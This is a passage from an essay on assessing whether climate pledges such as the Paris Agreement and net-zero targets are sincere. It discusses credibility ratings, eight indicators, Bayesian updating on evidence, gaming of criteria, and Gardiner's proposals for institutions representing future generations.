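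- They tell the public how far the policy falls short.

Critics should also say in advance what would change their minds. If they decide only after a sacrifice that it was really a bid for publicity, their charge can't be tested.

### Two standards that are too low

Defenders can make claims that are just as hard to refute. For example, people often call the Paris Agreement a success because it exists, a standard Gardiner criticizes. Getting nearly every government to sign anything took great diplomatic skill, but a shadow solution would also meet that standard.

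The other standard is that the world might conceivably still meet the agreement's goals. In 2024, for example, Climate Action Tracker's optimistic scenario gave a central estimate of 1.9°C of warming by 2100, so a defender of the agreement could truthfully say that warming could still stay below 2°C. That claim leaves out how likely the scenario is, and Gardiner thinks it is often wrong to rely on luck when so much is at stake.

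### Rating net-zero promises

Ratings of net-zero targets try to supply the missing judgement about likelihood. In 2023 Rogelj, Fransen and colleagues, in *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk*, asked three questions about each country's target:

1. Is it legally binding?
2. Does the country have a credible plan for reaching it?
3. Do its present policies already put emissions on a downward path over the next ten years?

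The European Union did well on all three questions, so its target got a "higher" confidence rating. A worse answer to any question meant a "lower" or "much lower" rating, which about 90% of targets received. CarbonCopy's *World at high risk due to the credibility gap* reports that only 12 of the 35 targets were legally binding.

The researchers then projected global warming several times, trusting more of the promises each time.

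| What the projection assumes | Median warming |
|---|---:|
| Current policies only | 2.6°C |
| Current policies and the higher-confidence net-zero targets | 2.4°C |
| The lower-confidence targets as well | 2.0°C |
| All net-zero targets | 1.9°C |
| All net-zero targets and all pledges for 2030 | 1.7°C at its peak |

The credible targets lowered projected warming by 0.2°C and the doubtful ones by another 0.5°C. Anyone who quoted the 1.7°C figure was therefore relying mostly on promises that the researchers did not expect governments to keep. Even if governments met the credible targets, there was a one-in-ten chance of 3.2°C.

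A law by itself seems to be weak evidence of a real commitment. Australia had written its net-zero target into law, yet Insurance Journal's *Most Nations Aiming for Net-Zero Fail to Meet Targets, Study Shows* (2023) lists it among the laggards. The low rating for the United States looks justified in hindsight, because Net Zero Tracker's *Global net zero commitments rise, even as U.S. federal government retreats* (2025) reports that the share of the world covered by national targets fell after the American government changed course.

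These ratings estimate whether a government will keep its promise, not how much the promise would achieve. Russia's Kyoto target would have looked very credible, because the country's emissions had already fallen below it when Soviet industry collapsed. A sincere government that has just adopted a difficult target would score badly until it had passed some laws. Rogelj and colleagues defend low-rated targets on similar grounds, saying that a target certain to be met adds no ambition. A low rating is therefore a reason to check again in a few years, and only weak evidence of a shadow solution.

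Companies, investors, cities and regions make net-zero promises too. In March 2022 the UN Secretary-General set up an expert group to write standards for them, and the United Nations' *Integrity Matters* describes the ten recommendations the group published that November. The group wanted significant near-term cuts, investments that match the promise, and "radical transparency", according to IISD's *Experts Issue Guide to Prevent Net-Zero Greenwashing by Non-State Actors*. One rule, reported in Down To Earth's *Non-state actors can't destroy the environment yet claim to be net zero* (2022), is that nobody should claim to be net zero while investing in new fossil fuel supply or destroying forests. Outsiders can check this fairly easily, and it is useful because it concerns what a company does with its money today, when its target may be nearly thirty years away.

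Few organizations meet even basic standards. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) found that 90 of 1,245 companies with targets, or 7%, met its minimum criteria, as did 14 of 216 regions and 13 of 337 cities. More than a quarter of the companies planned to use carbon removal, but only 4% had a separate target for it. Without one, a company can avoid saying how much it will cut its own emissions and how much carbon it will pay others to remove.

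### Eight indicators

The same questions can help with disarmament, vaccines or AI, with some changes in what to measure.

| Indicator | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Change from the counterfactual | Estimate what the signers would have done without the pledge, and compare | Nobody can observe that baseline, and a recession can look like success |
| Costs within the signers' own term | Add up the spending, taxes and lost sales due before they leave office | Waste is expensive too, and new technology can make a good policy cheap |
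| Automatic tightening | See whether the terms grow stricter without fresh consent from every member | The first terms may be so loose that tighter ones still change nothing |
| Independent verification | Find out who chooses and pays the inspectors, and whether they publish their findings | Inspectors may check plans and miss performance, as the pandemic index did |
| Money paid against money promised | Divide payments by promises, after allowing for inflation and relabelled aid | A government can easily pay a tiny promise in full |
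| Penalties | Compare the penalty with what a member would save by cheating | Members may promise less, or leave as Canada left Kyoto |
| Conduct when the pledge becomes costly | Watch what signers do after a recession, an election or a rival's breakthrough | The test may come too late, or signers may have other reasons to comply |
| Gap between praise and effect | Compare leaders' claims with independent forecasts from the same time | Supporters may oversell a good policy to get it passed |

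Costs are easiest to judge when a decision loses money at once. The legal scholar David Weisbach, who wants climate policy to rely on self-interest, argues that leaders could never explain to the public why they were closing a new power plant that works well and supplies cheap energy. If he is right, a government that closes one anyway is making a real sacrifice, though we would need to check that the plant was not already losing money. Gardiner points out that, by Weisbach's own account, existing infrastructure will produce most of the emissions the world can afford if it is to have even a 50% chance of staying below 2°C. So a government that promises to stay below 2°C but rules out early closures needs to explain how it will keep that promise.

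The Green Climate Fund, the largest climate fund for developing countries, shows why payment figures need careful reading. According to figures Gardiner cites, by 2023 it had committed $12.8 billion and paid out $3.6 billion, or 28%. Some of that delay is normal, because dams and sea walls take years to build. The way the fund divided its commitments is harder to excuse. The poorest countries and small island states were supposed to have priority, but only $2.18 billion, or 17%, was for helping them adapt to climate change.

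Leaders' praise for an agreement can suggest a shadow solution if it leaves out what the agreement needs to work. Jamieson has defended the Paris Agreement on the grounds that it depended on mass movements to push governments from below, so its failure was the public's fault. Gardiner replies that he does not recall this being a central theme of the speeches in 2015. His reply seems right, because leaders whose policy needs public pressure have good reason to ask for it, and telling people that the problem is solved gives them a reason not to apply it.

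### How far evidence should move us

An observation is informative if it is much more likely under one explanation than under another. Suppose a critic thinks a pledge is equally likely to be genuine or a shadow solution. She expects a genuine signer to keep a costly pledge 60% of the time, since honest governments also lose elections and run out of money. She expects a signer of a shadow solution to keep it 10% of the time.

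Now imagine 100 pledges of each kind. Sixty of the genuine signers and ten of the others keep their word, so 60 of the 70 kept pledges are genuine. If she sees a signer keep a costly pledge, her confidence that it is genuine should rise from 50% to about 86%. The same method gives results for other observations:

| What the signer does | Likelihood if genuine | Likelihood if a shadow solution | Confidence afterwards that it is genuine |
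|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keeps a costly pledge | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Breaks a costly pledge | 40% | 90% | 31% |
| Keeps an easy pledge | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Praises the agreement | 90% | 90% | 50% |

A signer's praise for a pledge is no evidence of sincerity, because sincere and insincere signers are equally likely to offer it. Keeping an easy pledge is almost no evidence either, so we learn little from Kyoto's perfect compliance. Breaking a hard pledge is weaker evidence of insincerity than keeping one is of sincerity, because many sincere signers fail.

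The result also depends on the reader's initial estimate. A reader who accepts Gardiner's account of why governments act might give a new pledge only a 10% chance of being genuine. Seeing the signer keep it at some sacrifice should raise her estimate to 40%. She and the first critic will still disagree, but the same event should raise both their estimates.

The result depends heavily on the 10% figure for shadow solutions. If their signers kept costly pledges half the time to protect their reputations, seeing a pledge kept would raise the first critic's confidence only to about 55%. Nobody knows the true figure, so it is worth writing down an estimate before the test, because someone who revises it afterwards can explain away any good behaviour.

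It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. A treaty without penalties often lacks independent inspectors too, because the governments that refused one refused the other. If each absence is three times as likely in a shadow solution as in a real commitment, and the two are independent, seeing both raises the chance of a shadow solution from 50% to 90%. If the second always comes with the first, seeing both raises it only to 75%.

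Real evidence is usually ambiguous. Net Zero Tracker found that the number of American companies with net-zero targets rose by 9% in a year when the US government was retreating from its own target. Targets had become less useful for pleasing the government, so the increase is some evidence of sincerity. But a target for 2050 is easy to announce, and companies may want to please investors or foreign customers. This is much weaker evidence than the closure of a profitable plant would be.

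### When signers learn the test

Once people know how critics will judge them, they may improve their scores without improving anything else. The Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford reports that the number of companies meeting Net Zero Tracker's minimum criteria rose from 45 to 90 in a year. Some probably made better plans, but others may have written plans that nobody in the company will use. A government can likewise pass a net-zero law that gives no court the power to enforce it.

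Indicators that cost money are harder to fake. Reviewers can also change some of their questions each year and examine a few commitments closely without warning. Changing the questions makes scores harder to compare over time, but that comparison is of little use if organizations have learned to game the questions.

A more serious danger is that criticism will discourage people who mean well. Baker and Roser, in *Tackle climate change, harmonization be damned?*, separate three reasons why a country might do less than it promised. They compare it to someone who has promised to send a friend a book by Saturday:

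- **Technical:** she posts it in time, but the post is slow.
- **Political:** she means to send it, then changes her mind.
- **Deliberate:** she never intended to send it.

The political kind can be hard to foresee. In Switzerland, most of parliament supported a major climate law, but voters rejected it. A critic who saw only the missed target might accuse the Swiss government of bad faith, even though it had tried to pass the law.

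Baker and Roser also warn that a strict rule about keeping promises may lead governments to promise less. Suppose a government could promise a 50% cut and achieve 40%, or promise 30% and achieve exactly that. Critics who punish only broken promises would push it towards the smaller cut. An ambitious goal can also strengthen a government's resolve and signal to others that it is willing to cooperate. But countries that keep their promises build the trust that later agreements need. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

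This is a good argument against treating every shortfall as a scandal, but it doesn't excuse governments that promise too little. In an example from the same paper, two neighbours share a garden and each should rake half of the leaves. If one rakes a quarter and then promises to rake a third, he earns little credit for keeping that promise. Critics should therefore measure a government's actions against both its pledge and its fair share of the work, though governments will dispute what is fair.

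Baker and Roser would aim public criticism at political and deliberate shortfalls. They suggest that, in principle, we could identify the deliberate ones by asking officials to bet on the outcome when they make the promise. More practically, governments could publish their own forecasts alongside their pledges. If the forecast already showed a miss, the public would know that the pledge was an aspiration. If officials hid such a forecast and it was later discovered, it would be strong evidence of bad faith, much as ExxonMobil's internal projections were.

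### Institutions for people who cannot complain

A government is a poor judge of its own sincerity, so someone else should do this checking. Gardiner describes a fairly modest reform in which an independent scientific body would assess each country under the Paris Agreement against concrete standards of responsibility. Unlike the global stocktake, this would show which countries' pledges were weak, but the governments that made those pledges would still decide whether to act on the findings.

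Gardiner's proposed global constitutional convention would go further. Its delegates would work out how new institutions for future generations should fit with national governments, perhaps through checks and balances. It would cover long-term dangers in general, not only climate change. The convention might replace the Paris process or run alongside it, and the new institutions could keep the useful parts of that process, such as its temperature goals and reporting rules.

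Bourban's objection, that the climate cannot wait for a convention, rests on assumptions that Gardiner disputes:

1. Only the near-term dangers of climate change matter.
2. A convention would have to take a long time.
3. Some other approach would be much faster and at least as effective.
4. People must choose between a convention and other approaches.
5. The only purpose of new institutions would be to deal with climate change.

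Gardiner's challenge to the fifth assumption seems the most convincing. Even if a convention came too late to prevent much warming, its institutions might still help with nuclear weapons or future technologies. He is also right that a convention need not stop cities and countries from acting in the meantime. But diplomats and campaigners have limited time, and governments might use the convention as a reason to postpone difficult decisions. Gardiner hopes instead that the prospect of strong new institutions will give existing climate talks more urgency.

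Another difficulty is who would speak for people who do not exist yet. They cannot vote for a delegate or dismiss a bad one, and living people disagree about what their descendants will need. A delegate might claim to speak for them while promoting a favourite present-day cause. Baker and Roser note that international decisions can include more of the people affected than national ones do, but that voters have less control over the officials who make them. A global body for future generations would probably have both features to an unusual degree.

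Gardiner rejects the idea of a climate dictator. Checks by national governments would limit abuse of power, but they would also let people alive today block the decisions that burden them most. Any design would probably face this trade-off, because a body strong enough to overrule selfish voters could also overrule sensible ones.

The proposal also needs the consent of the governments that would not accept a binding "shall" at the Paris climate talks. They might agree more readily to powers that began in 2050, after most of today's leaders had left office, but their successors could repeal those powers before they took effect. They might also agree at once to a council that could only publish reports, then praise it and ignore it. A government would give better evidence of a real commitment by obeying such a body's decision to block a project that living voters wanted.
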